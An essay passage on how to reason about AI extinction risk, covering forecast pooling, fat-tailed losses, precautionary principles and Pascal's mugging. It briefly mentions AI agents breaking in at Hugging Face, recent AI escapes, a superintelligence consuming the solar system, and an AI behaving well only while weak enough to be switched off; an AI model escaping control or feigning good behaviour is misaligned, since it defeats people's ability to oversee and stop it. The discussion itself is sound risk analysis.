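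The formula also can't separate the effect of AI from other influences on interest rates, such as government borrowing or an ageing population. A surge in borrowing to build data centres would raise rates even if nobody feared extinction. People who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would lower rates.

Low interest rates are evidence against the claim that investors expect doom within a decade, but they can't settle the dispute between the institute's forecasters. LEAP's 0.3% by 2030 corresponds to less than 0.1% a year, and AIRO's 6% by 2050 to about a quarter of a percent a year. Bond yields often move by that much for reasons unrelated to AI.

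### Combining forecasts that disagree

A government that consults several forecasters still has to decide which number to use. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%. Another method is to convert each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), take the geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), and convert the result back into a probability. The odds here are about 0.0001 and 0.111, and their geometric mean is about 0.0033, which gives a probability of 0.33%. The first method's answer is about fifteen times the second's.

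The right method depends on why the forecasters disagree.

| Why they disagree | What to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of them has the right model, and nobody knows which | Take the arithmetic mean | 5% |
| Both judged the same evidence and made errors that tend to cancel out | Take the geometric mean of the odds | 0.33% |
| Both started at 1% and then saw different, independent evidence | Combine the evidence with Bayes's rule | 0.11% |

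The arithmetic mean is correct in the first case for the same reason it is correct for urns. If one ball in 10,000 is black in one urn and one in ten is black in another, and a coin toss decides which urn is used, the chance of drawing a black ball is about 5%. A decision-maker who wants to minimise expected losses should use that figure. It hardly depends on the lower forecast. If the sceptic's forecast fell from one in 10,000 to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds would give about 0.03%.

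The geometric mean suits forecasters who are all trying to read the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Methods of this kind often do better on ordinary questions. But 0.33% is only a best guess at the probability, and a decision should also take into account how wrong that guess could be. When two forecasters are a thousandfold apart and their errors follow a bell curve in log odds, averaging over the remaining uncertainty brings the probability back up to about 7%. With a hundred forecasters who disagree as widely and whose errors cancel out, it would be about 0.4%. A low pooled estimate is therefore safe to use only if there are many forecasters and they don't share a bias.

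The method of averaging makes little difference for the 2022 tournament, where forecasts of 3% and 0.38% have an arithmetic mean of 1.7%, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%. It matters more for the 2023 study, where the same methods average forecasts of 20% and 0.12% to 10% and 1.7%, respectively.

Medians cause a similar problem. If 51 forecasters say 0.1% and 49 say 30%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is almost 15%. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the question with a median of 5% had a mean of 16.2%. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right should use 16.2%. The mean is easier to distort, though, because respondents who write 50% to mean "no idea" raise it considerably. The median fairly describes what a typical researcher thinks, but it can badly understate the risk a government should plan for.

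### What a good record proves

Ideally, people would find out who forecasts the next few years well and trust those forecasters about extinction. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 answered questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. But the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, because it used few questions and the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations.

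More questions of the same kind might not help much. Many of the questions so far concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which is why the rule of predicting no change did so well. Someone who followed that rule would predict every year that humanity will survive, and would be right every year until humanity went extinct. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters, so nobody knows whether skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to forecasting thirty years ahead.

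Short-term results are more useful for checking the assumptions behind an estimate. LEAP's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts those figures and learns that progress is rapid should move towards 10%, whether or not the experts have a good record. Superforecasters who thought extinction unlikely partly because they expected slow progress have a similar reason to reconsider.

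Faster progress won't settle the whole dispute, because the sceptics in the 2023 study already expected very capable AI this century but doubted that it would kill everyone. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If Bostrom has done so by then, the experts will deserve more trust about how fast AI develops. But the questions answered so far were about topics such as test scores, carbon capture and nuclear weapons, and none tested whether forecasters can predict what an AI will do once people have lost control of it.

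## The case for treating catastrophic tails differently

If humanity goes extinct, no forecaster or government can learn from having misjudged the risk. Some philosophers, economists and lawyers therefore think that a loss this large and final calls for different rules than ordinary risks do.

The mildest such rule is that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) applies this rule to AI and to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned of the danger. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but the essay argues that this is normal and that people have to work with rough probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Expected value already supports the rule, since a loss a thousand times as large counts equally at a thousandth of the probability. Other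 writers make the more ambitious claim that the usual cost-benefit methods go wrong when a loss is extreme and permanent.

### No second attempt

People learned to manage car accidents, earthquakes and epidemics by living through many of them. Nobody can do this with extinction, as Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* (2002), so people would have to foresee new threats and pay to prevent them. He expected them to do too little, because people may not fear a disaster enough if nobody has ever seen one like it, and because everyone benefits from prevention, so each country can leave the cost to others. In one of his scenarios, somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked.

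Bostrom also argued that people can face a risk even if the disaster later proves to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but people didn't know that at first, so Bostrom calls the test the first existential risk that humans created. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably call it a speculative risk because its true probability was zero, but it still made sense to do the calculations before the test.

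In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when people disagree about what a technology will do to humanity, they should give more weight to the bad prognosis than to the good one. He thought people may gamble with their own lives, but may not stake humanity's existence on the hope of improving it. This fits AI fairly well, because its makers mostly promise to improve a life that is already tolerable for many people. But Jonas's rule offers no way to separate a serious bad prognosis from a silly one, and it gives little guidance when building a technology and abandoning it both have bad prognoses.

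Bostrom took a more moderate position than Jonas. In a footnote, he accepted the precautionary idea that people must act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if the true danger turns out to be zero. He warned that stronger versions of this idea, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, easily become too simplistic.

His argument about trial and error applies only to a fatal error. People already have some smaller AI failures to study, such as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. How much they can learn depends on whether these failures resemble a fatal one. If an AI behaved well only because it was still weak enough for people to switch off, its good record would be very weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Engineers can still use trial and error on AI, but they need another reason to trust a system that nobody could stop.

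### How ignorance fattens the tail

The economist Martin Weitzman argued mathematically that, other things being equal, people who dislike risk should worry more about an unlikely disaster when its probability is vaguer. He made this argument about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), which criticized economists' tendency to dismiss extreme warming as "much too speculative to be taken seriously". His argument also bears on the charge that AI existential risk is mere speculation.

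Uncertainty about how much something varies can make extreme outcomes much more likely. Suppose a town has a flood wall five metres above a river's average yearly peak, and the peaks follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the town knows that the standard deviation is one metre, the chance that the river tops the wall in a given year is about one in 3.5 million. Now suppose the standard deviation is equally likely to be half a metre or one and a half metres. It is still one metre on average, but the yearly chance of a flood is now about one in 4,700. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is one and a half metres.

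Weitzman applied the same reasoning to humanity's future consumption, C, measured relative to a present level of 1. He made the standard assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Its value is C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much as today if consumption falls by half, and ten thousand times as much if it falls by 99%.

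Suppose the logarithm of future consumption has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Leaving aside people's impatience, the expected value of an extra unit in the future is then

E = exp(−ημ + ½η²s²)

which is finite. But nobody knows s. People have to estimate it from a limited number of observations, n, and Weitzman suggests thinking of each observation as the result of a scientific study. The forecast becomes an average over many bell curves, and there is no upper limit on how wide some of them might be. This average is a different curve, known as Student's t-distribution. It looks much the same in the middle, but it is *fat-tailed*, which means that extreme outcomes become rare so slowly that they can dominate the average.

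If consumption falls by x, measured in logarithms, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows like e^(ηx), where η measures risk aversion. For large x, the probability of such a fall shrinks roughly like 1/x^(n+k), where n is the number of observations and k reflects prior knowledge. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of the extra unit is infinite. More data makes extreme falls less likely, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

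The infinity, however, comes from consumption levels far too low for anyone to survive. With η = 2 and n + k = 10, value times probability shrinks until x = 5, where consumption is 0.7% of today's level, and then starts to grow. By x = 20, the product is about ten million times as large as at x = 5, but consumption is about one part in 485 million of today's.

Weitzman therefore put a floor under consumption, at the level where people die. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which is the money a population will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, divided by the number of deaths avoided. He took this to be roughly 100 times one person's yearly consumption, and thought the figure for civilisation must be much higher. With a floor, the expected loss is finite, but it depends heavily on where the floor is. In one example, Weitzman calculated that people would give up 83% of their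 consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, if the figure for civilisation is 1,000 times yearly consumption.

| Value placed on survival, in multiples of consumption | Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Share of consumption people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |

Nobody knows which row is right for civilisation, so an economist who leaves out the extreme tail has in effect chosen one without defending the choice.

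### A loss with a ceiling

William Nordhaus objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that Weitzman's infinite result depends on the loss growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the loss were unlimited, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting Earth were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention is very expensive.

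The result also depends on a very fat tail, so Nordhaus looked for one in ten-year falls in output per person across 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The worst was Liberia's 89% loss during its civil wars. The frequency of falls dropped so steeply with their size that, on his estimates, the infinite result would require η to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. These data are reasonable evidence about wars and oil shocks but poor evidence about AI, because Liberia could still receive aid from countries that were not at war, and records of national slumps cannot include human extinction.

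Nordhaus's better objection is that the theorem doesn't imply any policy. If an asteroid could cause an unlimited loss but nobody could deflect it, a government couldn't use the size of the loss to decide what to do. Likewise, an AI law is worth passing only if it makes the worst outcomes less likely, and the theorem can't show that any particular law would.

Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010) showed that fat tails may not strengthen the case for action if harm has a ceiling. He compared a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed forecast, each giving about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. If harm stops growing at 5°C, his formulas put the expected value of an extra unit of consumption at 7.9 with the fat tail and 10.4 with the thin one. If harm keeps growing up to 15°C, the values are 17.0 and 13.0. The thin-tailed forecast can produce the higher value because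 it gives more probability to moderate warming, which is already very harmful when the ceiling is low.

Pindyck wrote that if people face a near-existential threat that is "not totally improbable" and can do something about it, they should, and they don't need a theorem about tails to see this. But he pointed out that there are other catastrophes to prevent. If there were twelve, and preventing each seemed worth 10% of a country's output when considered alone, preventing them all would cost 120%, more than the country produces.

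The loss from extinction also has an upper limit, although people disagree about how high it is because they value future generations differently. Weitzman had anticipated the reply that such a limit removes his infinity. The result is still a very large number, and it depends on a limit nobody can justify precisely. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its particulars.

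One of those ideas does apply to AI. When someone is unsure how powerful AI will become, or how hard it will be to control, the worst possibilities often dominate the average, much as the higher of two conflicting forecasts does.

Weitzman also compared catastrophes sensibly, by asking what we know that limits the damage. For asteroids, astronomers have data on orbits and a record of past collisions. For genetically modified crops, natural selection has already tried countless mutations, and wild plants are the ones that survived. He thought climate change had no such limit. He also included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of other nightmares, though he felt that none was as critical as climate change. Pinker tries to supply such a limit for AI by arguing that it depends on people for chips and electricity, but there is far less evidence for that limit than the collision record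 provides for asteroids.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, considers tails from the perspective of whoever bears the loss. In 2013 he and Tetlock distinguished yes-or-no forecasts from real exposure, which depends on the size of the loss as well as whether it happens. Suppose two dangers each have a 5% chance of killing more than a million people, but the first has a fairly thin tail and the second a very fat one. A disaster that passes a million deaths might then kill 1.5 million people on average in the first case and 11 million in the second. A forecaster who answers "5%" to both questions is equally right about each, but the expected deaths from disasters that large are 75,000 for the first danger and 550,000 for the second.

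Taleb's distinction is a fair warning about the Forecasting Research Institute's questions on catastrophes that kill at least 10% of humanity. LEAP's forecast of a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 implies at least 41 million expected deaths, or 410 million if every such catastrophe killed everyone. The distinction matters much less for extinction, because that question already specifies how many people die.

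### When the safety argument is wrong

Arguments that a disaster is extremely unlikely may contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this in a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the report is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, and the possibility that the report is right adds only about one in a billion. The overall estimate is therefore about a thousand times the report's, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

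Assuming a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a hundred and one in a thousand biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. It reached fifteen because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

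Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis for an American collider put the yearly risk from a hypothetical form of matter at less than two in a billion. The calculation took about thirty steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, which raises the same survivorship problem as failed prophecies of extinction. Their corrected calculation still put the risk very low.

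*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^−40 for the later collider at CERN, near Geneva. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Mangano and a colleague argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so be harmless, and that neutral ones that could threaten the Earth would already have destroyed old stars. Disaster could happen only if all three arguments failed.

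Ord and colleagues point out that this correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. It therefore undermines both Yampolskiy's 99.99% and any claim that the chance of extinction from AI is one in a billion. If Yampolskiy's argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% in that case, the estimate falls to 81%. If a sceptic's argument gives one in 10,000 but has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 2% in that case, the estimate rises to about 0.2%, roughly twenty times the original. An estimate of 5% or 10% could move either way.

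The real weakness of this method is that its corrections use invented numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but argues that no model can calculate its own chance of being wrong, or how large the risk would be if it were, so the final figure must be a guess. That is true, but a critic who leaves out the second half of the formula is also guessing, because leaving it out treats it as zero. Zero is the least plausible guess for AI, because the arguments on both sides are much less secure than a physicist's.

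### Paying to keep a choice open

Someone who makes an irreversible decision gives up the chance to use what people learn later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this loss in 1974 for natural areas that development might destroy. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned the idea into a rule that regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option", which means paying something now to keep the power to prevent the harm later.

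Suppose a government can allow a powerful AI system now or wait five years. If the system is safe, it brings benefits worth 10 in each five-year period. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it brings no benefits and causes a permanent loss of 100. Over two periods, allowing it now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is positive, so the system passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if five years of research are certain to reveal any danger, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the government will then allow the system only if it is safe.

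The advantage is small and easily disappears.

| Assumption changed | Value of allowing it now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| The chance of danger is 5% | 14 | 9.5 |
| Research reveals a danger only half the time | 8 | 4 |
| Waiting itself carries a 2% chance of losing 100 | 8 | 7 |
| The permanent loss is 1,000 | −82 | 9 |

In general, waiting is better than allowing the system now if

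qpL > (1 − p)B + R

where p is the chance of danger, L the permanent loss, q the chance that research reveals the danger in time, B the benefits of one period and R any expected loss caused by waiting. This assumes that the government would still want a system that had passed the research. If q is zero, waiting never pays, however terrible L is. A pause in which nobody studies the danger is therefore a poor way to buy an option. If both L and R include human extinction, the lost benefits hardly matter, and the government has to judge whether waiting removes more extinction risk than it adds.

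Pindyck notes that irreversibility can also count against precaution. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, but nobody can recover the money spent on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild. Weitzman made the same point about investment in clean technology. For AI, the case for keeping options open is clearest when one choice is much easier to undo than the other. For example, a company that holds off on publishing a model for anyone to download can still publish it next year, but it can't take back the copies once it has.

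### Precaution with conditions

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has established its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the version from the 1992 Rio conference on the environment, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Governments still have to decide which measures are worth their cost. Someone who rejects the 10% estimates as speculation could accept this version.

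Stronger versions of the precautionary principle make whoever creates a risk prove that it is acceptable, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that such a rule "leads in no direction at all". Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so a government that applied the rule consistently would have to forbid every option.

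Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* accepted some precaution, agreeing that it makes sense to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as governments do with terrorism. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) then defended special precautions against worst cases on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss, politicians tend to delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The first two are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on the result, and only the third challenges expected value itself.

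When there are no probabilities, one possible rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it would probably make people worse off, but finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then recommend eliminating them anyway. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* mentions AI as a possible case in which people can list the outcomes but cannot give them probabilities. It warns that maximin, though tempting, has serious problems there too.

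In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a narrower principle on John Rawls's conditions for maximin. It applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle just by inventing a disaster.

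AI meets some of these conditions. Extinction is an unacceptable outcome, and the experiments and escapes of recent years make loss of control at least a realistic possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that the probabilities are unreliable. If they are right, AI also meets Gardiner's first condition, though that was not the point they set out to make. A government without reliable probabilities has more reason to consider a decision rule that doesn't need them, rather than relying on expected value.

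The condition about gains is much harder to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might give up most of AI's potential benefits in return for safety, but someone with an incurable disease might not. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and it is far from clear that restricting AI would.

### Risks on both sides

About 60 million people die each year. If medical advances from AI would eventually prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, delaying AI by a year would lead to about 600,000 more deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that equals the expected deaths from a 0.007% chance of extinction. If the delay reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.007 percentage points, it saves lives on average, even without counting future generations. If companies just do the same dangerous work a year later, the delay causes those deaths without reducing the risk.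 Anyone who calls for a delay as a precaution against extinction should therefore be able to explain what will happen during it to make AI safer.

The risk that precaution will concentrate power is harder to weigh because it may also be permanent. A government that restricts advanced AI to a few licensed companies, or to its own army, reduces the number of people who could cause an accident but gives those who keep access an advantage over everybody else. If they used that advantage to set up a dictatorship that nobody could remove, the result would be an existential catastrophe too. Jonas's rule doesn't settle this choice because both prognoses are bad, and maximin would require somebody to decide whether permanent tyranny is better than extinction. But an unrestricted race could also concentrate power if one company or country wins.

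The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a test for arguments that rely on a mere possibility. Before abandoning a technology because it might cause a disaster, people should check whether there is an equally good argument for the other side, such as that the technology might prevent a disaster. If there is, the two possibilities give no reason to choose either option. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why their formula doesn't rule out dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way dropping a pencil could end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so.

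AI could conceivably save humanity, for instance by stopping an engineered pandemic or helping to prevent a nuclear war. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the combined probability that those two dangers would cause extinction by 2100 at only about 0.08%, compared with 0.38% for AI. If we take these figures at face value, AI would offset less than a quarter of the danger it adds even if it removed both of the others. So the chance that AI prevents extinction doesn't cancel out the chance that it causes it, at least on the forecasts of the less worried group. Other people might put the benefits higher, but they would then have to argue for a different estimate, and pointing out that AI could save us would not be enough.

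Hansson's test is less helpful when two far-fetched possibilities almost cancel. If one is more likely than the other by one in a trillion and the stakes are large enough, that difference still determines which option has the higher expected value. The thought experiment called Pascal's mugging illustrates this absurdity. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that this objection has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

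## When a probability is too small to act on

Critics often compare concern about AI extinction to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the comparison to people who count the loss of all future generations. Multiplying a loss that large by almost any probability leads to the conclusion that preventing extinction should always come first. Narayanan and Kapoor think this idea strongly influences the AI safety community. If they are right, the forecasts hardly matter to the people who quote them, because those people would reach the same conclusion even if the probability were one in a trillion.

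### From the wager to the mugging

*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) quotes Blaise Pascal's summary of his wager: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." Heaven would be infinitely good, so any nonzero chance of it has infinite expected value, more than any earthly pleasure. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven. With infinite rewards on both sides, the calculation no longer favours belief.

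Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, replaced the infinite stakes of Pascal's wager with finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people. The threat is very unlikely to be real, and becomes less likely as the number grows. But the stranger can make the number vastly larger by adding a single symbol of mathematical notation, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to maximise expected value might give in to such a threat. He wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars.

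Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. The expected gain is 10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 days, minus the one day the wallet's contents are worth, so Pascal hands it over. If Pascal had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

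One common argument for maximising expected value is that it does well in the long run, because wins and losses average out. Nobody lives long enough for this to happen when the probability of winning is so small. Someone who accepted an offer like Pascal's every second for eighty years would have about a one in four million chance of ever collecting.

### Fifty thousand small trades

Most people think Pascal should refuse the mugger, but it is hard to find a general rule that justifies refusing. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the difficulty with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That seems an excellent deal, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the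 probability by a thousandth of its value. But if the person accepts enough of these swaps, they will have almost no chance of living any longer.

| Swaps made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 10^5,000 | 0.7% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so somebody who maximises expected years will make every swap and almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *reckless* if it implies that making every swap is right. They call it *timid* if it permits people at some point to refuse a swap to avoid a tiny drop in probability, however much the devil adds to the prize. The only alternative is to deny that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

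Timidity has strange consequences, though it sounds sensible. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The organiser offers to raise the prize to 10,000 lives for 99% of winning tickets and lower it to 999 for the rest. The next change raises the larger prize to 100,000 lives and lowers the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 changes of this kind, the smaller prize is zero and the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. Each change is surely an improvement, yet a timid theory can rank the original raffle at least as high as the final one.

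Some people defend timidity by saying that value has an upper limit, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. But then the good that anyone can do depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty might add very little value if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that recklessness, which Wilkinson calls fanaticism, is the lesser evil. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or pay for research with a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. His own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence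 with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. He also argues that donors who reject fanaticism would sometimes have to study ancient Egypt before choosing a charity, because the right choice could depend on how well people lived there.

Philosophers have not settled this. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, objected that the general principles behind such arguments conflict with fanaticism, and Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defended the Egyptian argument again. The evidence about jurors is a good reason not to dismiss a 1% chance of extinction, but a much weaker reason to let someone die of malaria for a chance of 1 in 10^100.

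### Where to put the cutoff

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Kosonen lists some suggested cutoffs in the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's cutoff and only just high enough to let Pascal refuse the mugger in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment. Monton thinks people may, within reason, choose their own cutoff.

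Anyone who adopts a cutoff must also decide what counts as a single outcome. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, illustrates the difficulty with a game. A computer picks a whole number between −1 and 10,000 at random, and the player wins that many dollars, or pays a dollar if the number is −1. The average win is almost $5,000, so the game is obviously worth playing. But each result has a probability just below 1 in 10,000, so a player who followed Buffon and ignored results that unlikely would ignore every possible result.

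Dividing time finely enough can make AI risk seem negligible in the same way. The AI models that forecast for the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.01% over the next year, which is Buffon's cutoff, and at 6% by 2050. Even at the higher yearly risk they forecast after 2030, the chance on any one day would be below 1 in 100,000. A government that applied Buffon's cutoff one day at a time would ignore the danger every day until 2050. Kosonen makes this point about a pandemic that starts between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon in 2055, and thinks it would be mad to dismiss a high overall risk in this way.

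Kosonen considers a better rule, called tail discounting. People who follow it rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes, so it no longer matters how finely they divide the remaining outcomes. But a trader could get them to pay for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts as fanatical as the ones it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

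### Is AI extinction that unlikely?

This matters for AI only if the relevant probabilities are tiny, but most published estimates of extinction by 2100 run from a fraction of 1% to tens of percent. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament was 38 times Buffon's cutoff, the highest of the three. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging when a risk is one in a million or higher, because people routinely insure against such risks or pay to reduce them.

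The same essay estimates very roughly that someone who crosses a British road without looking has an eight in a million chance of serious injury. If they do it once a day for eighty years, their chance of serious injury rises to about one in five. A critic could say that people look both ways because of that lifetime risk, so their habit doesn't show they would make a large sacrifice to avoid a single one-in-a-million danger. This is a fair objection to the essay's cutoff, but it hardly helps someone who wants to dismiss a risk of 1%.

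The case for reducing the risk doesn't have to rely on future generations. A 1% chance of losing all 8.2 billion people alive today amounts to 82 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that nobody can trust the 1% estimate, not that 1% is too small to act on.

Counting only people alive today also makes the mugger's trick impossible, because he can no longer raise the stakes without limit. At Pascal's odds of one in 10 quadrillion, a chance to save everyone on Earth is worth less than a millionth of one life in expectation.

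### The difference one action makes

A danger may be large but hard to reduce. If extinction has a 5% chance and a law would reduce it to 4.9%, the law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing extinction. A single researcher or donor will usually make far less difference. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that $1 billion of well-directed spending on AI safety would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which they considered conservative. If smaller sums work in proportion, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. Buffon and Condorcet would ignore a chance that small, but Monton would not.

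Kosonen thinks this is the best argument for ignoring existential risk because its probability is small, but she has a good reply. Suppose 100,000 people can each fire a missile at an approaching asteroid, at a small cost, and each missile has a 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance of success is above 99%. If each person applies Buffon's cutoff to their own missile, nobody fires and everyone dies. To avoid this, people have to consider what they can achieve together, and AI researchers and donors may then do the same.

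Voters also act on tiny probabilities. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an American voter had, on average, about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people consider voting a case of Pascal's mugging. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a rule that excludes mainstream work on the long-term future but still allows voting, seat belts and safer nuclear reactors. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, also calls it naive to say that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

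The asteroid example works because the missiles can reach the asteroid. Nobody has measured how much AI safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 is a guess. As Nordhaus points out about asteroids, a large danger doesn't justify spending money that won't reduce it.

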